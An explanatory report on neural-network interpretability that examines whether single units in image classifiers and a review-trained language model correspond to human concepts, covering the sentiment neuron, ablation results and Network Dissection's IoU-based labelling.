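# Single units in convolutional networks and the concepts they correspond to

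## What it means for a unit to correspond to a concept

A convolutional neural network is a program, usually for processing images, that learns from examples. It is made of layers, each containing many small computing elements called units. Training adjusts the numerical weights inside the units until the network's outputs are mostly right, such as "bedroom" for a photograph of a bedroom. Nobody decides in advance what a unit in the middle of the network should respond to, but researchers keep finding units in trained networks that respond strongly to one recognisable thing, such as fur, a lamp or a curve. These findings led to the general claim that individual units correspond to concepts people already have.

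If each unit corresponds to a concept, someone can explain a network one unit at a time. They can describe a layer of 256 units with a list of 256 names, and explain a decision by stating which named units contributed and by how much. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an "ideal" image classifier in which each unit fires only for one specific visual feature, such as the colour red. The paper presents this as a hypothetical that would be very convenient if it were true of networks.

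If the claim that units correspond to concepts is only partly true, people can still name every unit, and some of the names will mislead with no outward sign. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) worries about this because some explanation tools for end users are already built on the claim. He adds that if networks trained only to predict end up with our concepts, that would suggest that human categories arise naturally from solving hard prediction problems.

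### How a convolutional layer works

To a network, an image is a grid of numbers. A filter is a much smaller grid of weights. The layer places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and writes down the sum. Then it slides the filter one step along and does the same again until it has covered the image. Take a 3×3 image in which 0 is dark and 1 is bright, and a 2×2 filter:

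$$I=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\qquad K=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

In the top left position the filter covers four zeros, so the sum is 0. One step to the right it covers a dark column next to a bright one, and the sum is (−1×0) + (1×1) + (−1×0) + (1×1) = 2. The lower left position gives 0 again. At the lower right only half of the bright column remains, and the sum is 1. The result is a new, smaller grid:

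$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

This filter responds to vertical edges that run from dark on the left to bright on the right. A full edge scores 2 and half an edge scores 1. A uniformly bright patch scores 0, because the weights cancel. The output grid is the filter's channel, each number in it is an activation, and the grid for a given image is an activation map. *Two-stage Convolutional Neural Network for pseudo six-dimensional phase space reconstruction* (2026) gives the map's size as (H−M+1)×(W−N+1) for an image of H×W numbers and a filter of M×N weights that moves one step at a time. Most networks then pass each sum through a simple non-linear function. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, so the −2 from an edge running the other way becomes 0 in the map.

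A layer has many filters and so produces many channels, and the next layer takes all of them as its input. Its filters therefore have depth: one small grid of weights for each incoming channel. As *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) explains, the layer slides each of these grids over its own channel and adds the resulting maps together, position by position. If i runs over the incoming channels, and u and v over the rows and columns of the filter, the activation of unit j at position (p, q) is

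$$a_j(p,q)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i\sum_{u,v} w_{ji}(u,v)\,a_i(p+u,\,q+v)\Big)$$

where σ is the non-linear function (many networks also add a constant inside the brackets). A second-layer unit with positive weights on a vertical-edge channel and a horizontal-edge channel can thus respond to corners. Repeated over several layers, the same operation yields more elaborate detectors. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short post on the image classifier GoogLeNet, describes a progression from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

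The early and much-cited *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examines networks with 96 channels of 55×55 activations in the first convolutional layer and 256 channels of 13×13 in the fifth. The fifth layer therefore outputs 43,264 numbers for each image. All 169 activations in a channel come from one filter applied at different places, so it makes sense to count the filter and its channel together as one unit, which gives 256 units in that layer. Some authors instead call each position in a channel a neuron, so it helps to check which they mean.

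Each activation depends only on a patch of the image, and the patch is larger in deeper layers. In theory, a position in the last pooled convolutional layer of these networks depends on a square 195 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues measured the effective size by covering small parts of the image and recording how much the activation changed. In the network trained on scenes, it averaged about 72 pixels. A late unit therefore responds to something smaller than the scene but much larger than an edge, so it could plausibly correspond to an object or part of one.

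### Concepts, and two ways to store them

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, and Freiesleben avoids the dispute by asking what concepts let people do. They let people sort things, so someone who has the concept of a metro can tell which transport systems are metros. They also let people perform tasks, so a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has not met before. On his account, a concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. This report's working definition is similar: a concept is a property that people can name and recognise across examples, such as a colour, a texture, an object or the sentiment of a text.

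Freiesleben cites work by Ilyas and colleagues on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny alterations that make a classifier fail. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that classifiers also rely on patterns that reliably predict the right answer but that people do not use. A fine texture typical of sweaters might be one such pattern. A unit that matches no recognisable concept may therefore still help the network classify images.

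A network may represent a human concept without having a single unit for it. A local code gives each concept its own unit, while a distributed code represents a concept by a pattern of activity across many units, each of which also helps represent other things. The distinction comes from both neuroscience and computing. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates it with examples by Thorpe (1989) in which units represent coloured shapes. The table shows three codes for similar objects, with negative activations allowed to keep the arithmetic short.

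| Object | Four units, one per object | Two units: colour, shape | Two mixed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Red circle | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 2 |
| Blue square | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| Blue circle | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, −1 | −2, 0 |

Whether a code is local depends on the concept. In the middle column, "red" has its own unit, while "red square" is represented only by a combination of units. Zhou and colleagues similarly observe that a bedroom in a real image consists largely of beds, lamps and walls, so units for objects form a distributed code for scenes.

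The mixed units in the last column hold colour plus shape and colour minus shape. Neither unit tracks colour, but their sum is 2 for both red objects and −2 for both blue ones, so the next layer can recover colour perfectly. Colour is a direction here, meaning a weighted combination of units, in this case with equal weights, and someone who inspected the units one at a time would not find it.

### Activation maximisation

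Activation maximisation, the basic method for finding out what a unit responds to, involves finding the inputs that activate the unit most strongly and seeing what they have in common. A convolutional unit produces a whole activation map for each image, so the map must first be reduced to a single score. Summing the map favours images in which the pattern appears in many places, while taking its maximum favours images with one strong occurrence, which may occupy only a small part of the image and be harder to interpret.

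The simplest way to find images that strongly activate a unit is to search an existing collection and keep those with the highest activations. The alternative is to synthesise an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that synthesis has a great advantage because it separates what causes the activation from what merely tends to appear alongside it. If every dog in the collection sits on grass, the top images cannot show whether the unit responds to the dog or to the grass.

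Unconstrained synthesis produces noisy, high-frequency patterns that excite the unit but resemble nothing in a photograph. Researchers suppress these patterns by penalising fine noise, by requiring the image to keep exciting the unit when slightly shifted or rotated, or by guiding the search with a separate model of natural images. Stronger constraints make the image look more natural, but they also make it harder to tell how much of the image came from the unit.

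A single synthesised image can mislead about what a unit detects. In an example from Olah and colleagues, an image synthesised for one GoogLeNet unit had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then generated several images at once, with an added term that rewarded differences among them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. Real photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

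The table of shapes shows the limits of activation maximisation. For the first mixed unit, the method would return red squares, and an investigator would label it the red-square unit, although it is half of a code for colour and half of a code for shape. Freiesleben adds that people tend to find the concepts they expect in ambiguous pictures, and that the method does not show what the rest of the network does with the unit's output.

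### Five questions

The claim "this unit detects lamps" can mean several things, and a unit may satisfy one meaning but not another, so it helps to ask five separate questions.

1. Selectivity: does the unit respond to the concept more strongly than to other things?
2. Coverage: does it respond to most instances of the concept?
3. Causal role: does changing the unit's output change the network's behaviour in the way the concept would lead one to expect?
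4. Exclusivity: does the unit respond to nothing else, and does nothing else in the network carry the concept?
5. Generality: what share of the network's units are like this?

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 photographs, 100 of which contain a lamp, and a unit is active on 20 photographs, 18 of which contain a lamp. The unit is strongly selective for lamps, because 90% of the photographs that activate it contain one, compared with 10% of the whole collection. But its coverage is only 18%, because it is inactive on the other 82 photographs with lamps. Much of the published evidence consists of units' strongest responses, and an investigator who looked only at those would see almost nothing but lamps and would never learn about the other 82.

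Testing whether a unit has a causal role requires intervening on the network. The usual method is ablation, which means setting the unit's output to zero or another fixed value and seeing what the network gets worse at. If ablating a unit that responds to lamps makes the network slightly worse at everything, the unit was useful, but this doesn't show that the network used it for lamps. If ablation has no effect, the network may never have relied on the unit, or other units that respond to lamps may have compensated, in which case the unit lacks exclusivity.

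Exclusivity can also fail in the other direction, when one unit corresponds to several concepts. Sometimes the concepts are related. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) mentions a filter that seems to respond to animal torsos and so helps to characterise sheep, cows and horses. A broader name can cover related concepts like these, but not the concepts of a polysemantic unit, which have no evident connection.

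Others have divided the problem similarly. For Freiesleben, part of a model represents a concept only if it activates when the concept is present and if removing or manipulating it removes or alters the concept's effect on the prediction. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) distinguishes methods that measure the similarity between a concept and a unit's activations from methods that intervene to establish causation. *FADE* (2025) scores descriptions of language model features on clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness, and the faithfulness score is also causal. These schemes evaluate one unit or feature at a time. Generality has to be assessed separately, because a layer could contain a dozen perfect lamp detectors even if its remaining units had no clear subject.

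### Where the citations lead

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) is often cited for the claim that filters correspond to concepts. The paper introduces a method for explaining a classifier's predictions filter by filter and was not intended to test that claim. Achtibat and colleagues write that the "literature suggests" that structures inside networks encode concepts humans can understand, especially in the higher layers, and they cite six works. In a supplementary survey, they describe the same six works as observing that such concepts emerge in neurons. Elsewhere in the paper, they grant that, in general, sets of filters encode concepts. This last statement is the most cautious of the three and the hardest to reconcile with reading each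 filter as one concept.

In the oldest of the six studies, Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with the same architecture. One, taken from Jia (2013), was trained on 1.3 million images sorted into 1,000 object categories, and the other on 2.4 million images sorted into 205 kinds of scene. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most, cut each down to the region responsible, and asked online workers to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit. In each layer, around 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. The network trained on scenes had more units that corresponded to objects than the one trained on objects, although its training labels did not identify the objects in a scene.

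That is a striking result about selectivity and a first estimate of generality, but it has little bearing on coverage, because the workers saw only top images and were told to name a theme even when none was obvious. Zhou and colleagues also reduced images to the minimum that the scene network needed to classify them correctly, and the bed remained in 87% of the bedroom images. So the network as a whole relies on beds, but this doesn't show whether it does so through a bed unit.

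The second citation, Olah and colleagues' article, is an odd one to rely on. It shows many units with a clear subject, but also one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. From this unit, Olah and colleagues conclude that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. Three later works on image networks complete the list's convolutional references: Bau and colleagues' *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network* (2020), the *Circuits* thread by Cammarata and colleagues (2020), and *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* by Goh and colleagues (2021). The six references are also less independent than they appear, because Olah is an author of three of them and the studies by Zhou and by Bau share authors.

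The remaining paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), studies a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and carries an internal state forward. The network has a single layer of 4,096 units and was trained to predict the next byte of text in Amazon product reviews. Unlike a convolutional network, it has no filters or activation maps. One of its units tracks whether a review is favourable. This supports the general idea that training can concentrate a nameable concept in a single unit, but it is not evidence that the filters of an image classifier do the same.

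## The sentiment unit in a language model trained on reviews

Radford and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict text would also learn to summarise a review well enough for a simple classifier to tell whether it was favourable. They trained it on Amazon product reviews so that it would be good at sentiment, but they were not looking for a single unit that tracks sentiment. In *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the blog post announcing the work, their employer OpenAI reported that they were very surprised to find the concept in a form people could recognise.

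### How the network processes a review

The training text contained more than 82 million reviews, or about 38 billion bytes. In English text, a byte is usually one character. After each byte, the network updates its units and outputs a probability for each possible next byte, and training raises the probability of the actual next byte. Training uses no star ratings or other labels. Radford and colleagues went through the reviews once, which took about a month on four graphics processors. By the end, the network's uncertainty averaged 1.12 bits per byte, equivalent to a choice between slightly more than two equally likely characters.

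The network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network in which each unit keeps a running value called its cell state. When a byte arrives at step t, unit j updates its cell state by the rule

$$c_j(t)=f_j(t)\,c_j(t-1)+i_j(t)\,g_j(t)$$

Here g is a proposed new value between −1 and 1, while f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new one to add. The network computes all three from the incoming byte and the previous outputs of all the units. Suppose a unit's value is 0.6 when the network reaches the end of the word "horrendous". With f = 0.9, i = 0.5 and g = −0.8, the value drops to 0.54 − 0.40 = 0.14. With f = 1 and i = 0, it would stay at 0.6, so a unit can hold a value over a long stretch of text. Radford and colleagues used a multiplicative LSTM, in which the weights that link one step to the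 next also depend on the incoming byte, because it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM.

Storing a review's sentiment helps the network predict the next letter. After "I am very d", an "e" (for "delighted") is more likely in a favourable review, and an "i" (for "disappointed") in an unfavourable one. Radford and colleagues suggest this is one reason the unit arose. They also suspect that the network's gates contributed, because gates act on each unit's value separately and may therefore lead the network to store a property in one unit instead of spreading it over many. If the gates are the main reason, we can learn little from the finding about image classifiers, which usually don't have gates.

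### Finding the unit

To test what the finished network had learned, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through it, took the 4,096 cell states after the last byte and squashed them into the range from −1 to 1. They then trained a logistic regression on these numbers. This is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and calls the review favourable if the total is high enough. They also applied an L1 penalty, so training minimised

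$$\sum_n \log\Big(1+e^{-y_n\left(b+\sum_j w_j x_{nj}\right)}\Big)+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

where x is the value of unit j after review n, y is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, w is the unit's weight, and b is a constant. The first term measures how badly the classifier does on the labelled reviews. The second charges it for every weight that isn't zero, at a price set by λ, so the classifier drops any unit that improves its predictions by less than it costs.

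OpenAI reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that one of them predicted sentiment very well by itself. Radford and colleagues plotted this unit's final values for film reviews from IMDB. The values formed two clearly separated humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive reviews.

A single cut-off on the unit's value classifies 92.30% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for the classifier that uses all 4,096 units. The single unit beats a strong earlier method that was trained on labelled reviews and used sequences of up to three words (91.87%). The best result at the time was 94.09%, from a method that learned from both labelled and unlabelled reviews.

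This is better evidence of selectivity than a set of top images, because it covers every review in the test set. It is also good evidence of coverage. Half the IMDB test reviews are favourable and half are unfavourable, so even if all the unit's errors fell in one half, it would still classify about 85% of that half correctly. But the test includes only film reviews, so it doesn't show how the unit responds to other kinds of text.

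### Whether other units carry sentiment too

The gap of 0.58 points shows that a linear classifier that already has this unit's value gains little from the other 4,095 units. Radford and colleagues concluded from the gap that almost all the information about sentiment that the network retains is in this one unit, but the other units may contain the same information. Similarly, someone who has read one thermometer in a room learns almost nothing from a second, even though the second also shows the temperature.

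The L1 penalty can hide units that carry information about sentiment. When two units carry much the same information, training can reduce the penalty by setting the weight of the unit with the weaker signal to zero. A large weight therefore helps in finding a good unit, but a zero weight is poor evidence that a unit is unrelated to sentiment.

A better test is to remove the sentiment unit and retrain the classifier. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this with the weights Radford and colleagues released. They used four collections of reviews, three of them consisting of short texts, and split the data into training and test sets themselves. The table gives the percentage of test reviews that each classifier got right.

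| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All but the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit alone | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowers the score by at most 0.66 points. On every collection, the other 4,095 units together score higher than the sentiment unit alone. The table also shows that the unit alone comes closer to the full set on IMDB, where Radford and colleagues reported the 0.58-point gap, than on the three collections of short texts, where it falls about three points short.

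Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (sentences from film reviews), each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most outperformed the sentiment unit. Only about 2% of the random samples would include the sentiment unit by chance, so its presence can't explain the result. The researchers also found other single units that rivalled it, though many units were poor predictors. These results show fairly decisively that plenty of sentiment information lies outside the sentiment unit.

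Two of their other conclusions need more care. They write that the unit seems to hinder the classifier on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where accuracy rises from 91.76% to 91.87% without it. The test set has roughly 1,800 sentences, so this is a difference of two sentences and could easily be chance. Their ablation removes the unit only from the classifier's inputs, not from the running network. The unit still fed into all the others at every step of each review, so some of the information they carry may have come from it. The experiment shows that many units in the final state carry information about sentiment, but not that the network could have computed it without this unit.

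The unit is still unusual. With a single cut-off, it performs as well as about 100 ordinary units combined with well-chosen weights.

### Steering the text that the network writes

The network can also write reviews one byte at a time, sampling each byte from its predicted probabilities and feeding it back in as input. Radford and colleagues did this while overwriting the sentiment unit at every step with +1 for positive or −1 for negative. The samples they print include "Best hammock ever!" for +1 and, for −1, a complaint about a package that arrived blank, which includes the line "A waste of time and money."

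The printed samples have exceptions, mostly on the negative side. One begins "Great little item" before describing a problem with a crib, and another praises the fit of a cover at first but ends in disappointment. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that the negative reviews sometimes contain positive sentences. They suggest the training text may be responsible, since it has more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. On the positive side, one sample is mostly a confused remark about a newsletter, with "Great stuff" in the middle.

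This intervention on the running network changes the output in the direction expected of a sentiment unit, which is the best evidence that the unit has a causal role. But Radford and colleagues print only ten samples and don't count how often the steering works. OpenAI's blog post nevertheless calls the unit "a direct dial" for sentiment.

In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) later measured how well fixing the sentiment unit works. They used an implementation of the same architecture, also with 4,096 units. They gave it 1,000 real reviews as prompts and had it write 20 new reviews for each, with and without fixing the unit to match the prompt's sentiment. A separate classifier, about 96% accurate on real reviews, judged whether each new review had the intended sentiment. On Amazon reviews, fixing the unit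 raised the success rate from 63.2% to 70.7%. On Yelp reviews, which mostly cover local businesses such as restaurants, the rate went from 71.0% to 70.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

These figures are much less impressive than the printed samples. They come from a different implementation, whose unit may be weaker than the original. Nearly 30% of the steered reviews had the wrong sentiment, even though the prompts already push the text towards the right one. The unit influences what the network writes, but other parts of the network evidently matter too.

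### What the unit tracks, and where it fails

Radford and colleagues describe the unit's value as a running estimate of the local sentiment of a review, so "sentiment" is a slightly broad name for what it tracks. OpenAI's post shows the value at each character of the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film". The value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. So the unit does more than react to individual words, and it seems to revise the estimate when a sentence is complete.

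Rakesh Chada (2017), in *Sentiment Neuron*, a blog post on the released network, saw the same jumps at the ends of sentences in Yelp reviews. He classified these reviews using only the sign of the unit's value, with no labelled examples, and got 93.67% right. In one of the failures he shows, the value was positive for a sarcastic opening and turned positive at the end, where the writer was praising a different restaurant. In another, the value stayed positive through clearly negative phrases, and Chada could not see why.

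The last words of a text strongly influence a running estimate. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this by adding "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of each test text. For the classifier that uses all 4,096 final values, accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank fell from 91.76% to 52.17% with "Wonderful" and to 72.16% with "Terrible". IMDB reviews are about ten times as long, and one added word made little difference to accuracy on them, but ten added words brought it close to 50%. Some of the drop is reasonable, since a person might also hesitate over a glowing sentence that ends in "Terrible". But when Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each unit's value over the whole text instead of taking the last one, the extra words had almost no effect. The earlier values therefore contained information about the rest of the review that the final state underweighted.

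Other limits come from the training text. On 598,000 Yelp reviews, the accuracy of the full set of units levelled off after about ten labelled examples, rising only about one more percentage point as the number of examples grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that uses the most frequent words and phrases. Radford and colleagues point out that Yelp reviews discuss things like hospitality and location, which hardly come up in product reviews. The network did worse on text less like reviews. When it rated how closely two sentences are related in meaning, using sentences such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", its ratings had a correlation of 0.792 with human ratings, compared with 0.868 for the best method listed. These results concern the network as a whole, but they suggest that its units represent what matters in product reviews rather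 than language in general.

### Other networks and other concepts

Others who trained the same kind of network also found a sentiment unit. *sentiment discovery*, a code repository from NVIDIA, reports that one strong sentiment unit emerged early in training. It was unit 1285, rather than unit 2388 as in the original network, and in some training runs its sign was reversed, so that high values meant negative sentiment. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, this unit alone reached 86.71% accuracy, compared with 91.27% for a classifier that used 107 units. Donnelly and Roegiest also found such a unit in the network they trained, again with the sign reversed. Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Language Modeling*, matched the original network's accuracy after hours of training but did not examine individual units.

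Whether a sentiment unit appears depends on the amount of training text. For the bachelor's thesis *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models*, Denk (2018) trained similar networks on 0.2, 2 and 20 million Amazon reviews, and no sentiment unit appeared with the smallest set. Denk also looked for a unit for spam in emails, with mixed results, and for one that separates happy from sad song lyrics, without success. The failure with lyrics is weak evidence against the general idea, because the network was trained on fewer than 58,000 songs, and 200,000 reviews had not been enough for sentiment. In *concept neurons*, a student project that applied the same method to parts of speech, a single unit was enough to identify some parts of speech, but others required several.

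In its post, OpenAI says it believes this is a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step of their input. In the test furthest from review text, Alley, Khimulya and colleagues (2019) trained a multiplicative LSTM with 1,900 units to predict the next amino acid in 24 million protein sequences (*Unified rational protein engineering with sequence-only deep representation learning*). They report a single unit that separates helices from sheets, two common shapes into which stretches of a protein fold. The unit's value has a correlation of 0.33 with helices and −0.35 with sheets. It therefore accounts for only about 11% of the variation in helices and 12% in sheets, which makes this unit much less clear-cut than the one for sentiment.

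The original network provides only one named unit out of 4,096 as evidence on whether single units generally correspond to concepts, and the researchers had that unit's concept in mind when they chose the training text. Chada looked at some of the other units with large weights and saw no obvious pattern in how they responded, although fixing unit 801 seemed to affect the sentiment of generated text. It is not known what the remaining units represent or whether people would have names for it.

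*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that, across a range of later and larger language models, a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text, and that intervening on this direction changes the models' behaviour. The sentiment unit would be the special case in which such a direction lies along one unit.

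## Network Dissection: matching units to labelled objects

Radford and colleagues could find the sentiment unit because they already had reviews labelled by sentiment. Measuring what share of a network's units correspond to concepts requires checking every unit in a layer, including those for which nobody has a concept in mind. Researchers first did this for image classifiers by asking people to name what each unit responded to. Later they automatically compared each unit's activations with images in which people had already outlined the objects.

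### Object units in a network trained on scenes

When Zhou and colleagues compared a network trained on scenes with one trained on objects, they also had the workers sort the theme of each unit's top images into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up through textures, surfaces, parts and whole objects to scenes. To catch careless answers, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and a worker could submit the task only after marking all three as misfits.

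In both networks, the early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, and the later layers had more for objects and scenes. Zhou, Bau and colleagues later gave exact counts for the scene network in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017). They asked new raters whether the descriptions people had written for each unit were valid, and counted only the units whose descriptions passed.

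| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a confirmed description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

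Object units make up 2% of the first layer and 45% of the fifth. The two object units in the first layer are probably mistakes. Units there respond to patches less than 20 pixels wide, and when another group of raters judged the two descriptions, only half of the votes were positive. In the fifth layer, 76% of units have a confirmed description, and people could not convincingly name the other 62.

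Zhou and colleagues originally classified 141 of the 256 units in the fifth layer as object units, somewhat more than the later check confirmed. Fifteen of the 141 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Each lamp unit preferred a particular type of lamp, so none of the six covered lamps in general.

Most of the objects that had their own units were ones that help to tell scenes apart. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how many kinds of scene it is the best clue to (0.84) than with how often it appears in scene images (0.54). The object-trained network, whose training categories include many animals, had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs. Networks seem to develop units for concepts that are useful for their training task, and these overlap with human concepts where people would use the same clues.

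### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Paying people to look at every unit is slow, and impractical for a network with thousands of units per layer. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with a fixed set of labelled images. The method treats each unit as if it were a program for outlining a concept in an image, and measures how well it outlines each concept labelled in the set.

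The images come from Broden (short for "broadly and densely labelled"), which merges five existing collections. Broden has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to 1,376 labels but only 1,197 different concepts, presumably because some words fall into more than one category. Most labels apply to individual pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". On average, each object appears in 491 images and each scene in 38.

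For each unit, the method then goes through the following steps.

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image. The method fills the gaps by bilinear interpolation, so a point halfway between activations of 2 and 6 gets the value 4.
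4. Mark every pixel that reaches the threshold as active.
5. Compare the active pixels with the labelled pixels of every concept.

The threshold in the second step is strict. In a 13×13 map, a unit can exceed its threshold at an average of only 0.85 of the 169 positions per image. A unit that exceeds it at ten positions in one image must stay below it at every position in about eleven others to keep that average.

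The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), with the sums taken over the whole dataset. If M is the set of active pixels of unit k in image x, and L is the set of pixels labelled with concept c, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose there are only three images and the concept is "lamp".

| Image | Active pixels | Lamp pixels | In both | In either |
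|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 22 |
| 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 32 | 8 | 40 |

The IoU is 8/40 = 0.20. Image 2 lowers the score because the unit misses a lamp, and image 3 lowers it because the unit is active where there is no lamp. Workers shown only the top images would never see image 2.

The method labels the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, and counts the unit as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04. To score a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that have at least one detector.

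### What a score of 0.04 means

An IoU cut-off of 0.04 requires very little overlap. Suppose a unit's active region and the lamps each cover 100 pixels and overlap in 8 pixels. The IoU is 8/192, or about 0.042, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 92% of its active region lies outside lamps and it misses 92% of the lamp area.

Such a unit is related to lamps. If its active region and the lamps each covered 0.5% of all pixels and were unrelated, they would share about 0.5% of their area by chance, and this unit's overlap is 16 times as large. It would be fair to say that the unit responds more to lamps than to most things, but calling it a "lamp detector" overstates the match.

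The strict threshold also limits how high a score can go. If a unit is active on 0.5% of pixels and a concept takes up 5%, the unit can cover at most a tenth of the concept, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.10. A concept that takes up more than an eighth of all pixels could hardly ever pass the cut-off. Because IoU combines selectivity and coverage, a low score may mean either that the unit is often active on other things, or that it is active almost only on the concept but misses most instances of it.

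On their project page, Bau and colleagues show 30 of the better units from three networks, matched to houses, dogs, trains, plants and airplanes. Their IoU scores run from 0.058 to 0.293, and about half are below 0.14. Two regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.14 when about a quarter of each overlaps the other, and 0.293 when 45% does.

The threshold affects which label a unit gets. Zhou and colleagues tried values from 0.25% to 4% in their extended 2017 paper. With a looser threshold, more units got general labels such as colours and textures. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at looser thresholds the best label for both was "brown". They chose 0.5% because it brings out specific concepts. That is reasonable for finding what activates a unit most, but the label then describes only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations, and later layers receive the rest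 too.

A more basic difficulty is that some concept always has the highest IoU, so every unit gets a label from the list, and a poor match is excluded from the count only if it falls below the low cut-off. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that responds to something missing from Broden, such as the corner of a room, will not get a correct label. A unit that responds to something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may match "chair" so weakly that it is not counted. The number of detectors can therefore be higher or lower than the number of units with a recognisable subject.

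### How well the labels satisfy people

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters the 15 image patches that most strongly activated each unit and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. They checked only units that already had a confirmed human description. In the fifth layer of the scene network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

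The 71% covers only the units that people could name. The check supported the labels of about 138 of the fifth layer's 256 units, or 54%. In the extended paper by Zhou and colleagues, support in this layer was highest for scene labels (86%) and lowest for texture labels (39%), with object labels at 75%.

Some of the disagreements are not clearly errors. For one unit in the fourth layer, people wrote "windows" and the automatic label was "chequered". For another, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the automatic label was "crosswalk". Each unit's top images probably fit either name, and the people who described the units saw only those images. The automatic labels are based on many more images, because the method compared the units with every concept in Broden, but they still reflect only each unit's strongest activations.

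### Differences between networks and training tasks

Bau and colleagues applied the method to the last convolutional layer of several well-known image classifier designs. In the extended paper, which adds one more design, ResNet matched the most different concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This order doesn't establish that deeper networks have clearer units, because the layers differ greatly in size. ResNet's has more than 2,000 units and VGG's has 512. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of units, VGG came first. They prefer the plain count as a measure of how many concepts a network covers, but grant that it may favour large networks. The ratio matters more for the claim that units in general correspond to concepts.

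Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than networks trained on single objects, as in the earlier study with human workers. Networks trained without human labels matched fewer. They learned from tasks such as putting shuffled pieces of an image back in place or guessing the sound that goes with a video frame, and they had many texture units but few object units. One of them, trained to add colour to grey images, had almost no colour units, which makes sense because its input had no colour. Bau and colleagues suggest that the units represent whatever concepts the task requires.

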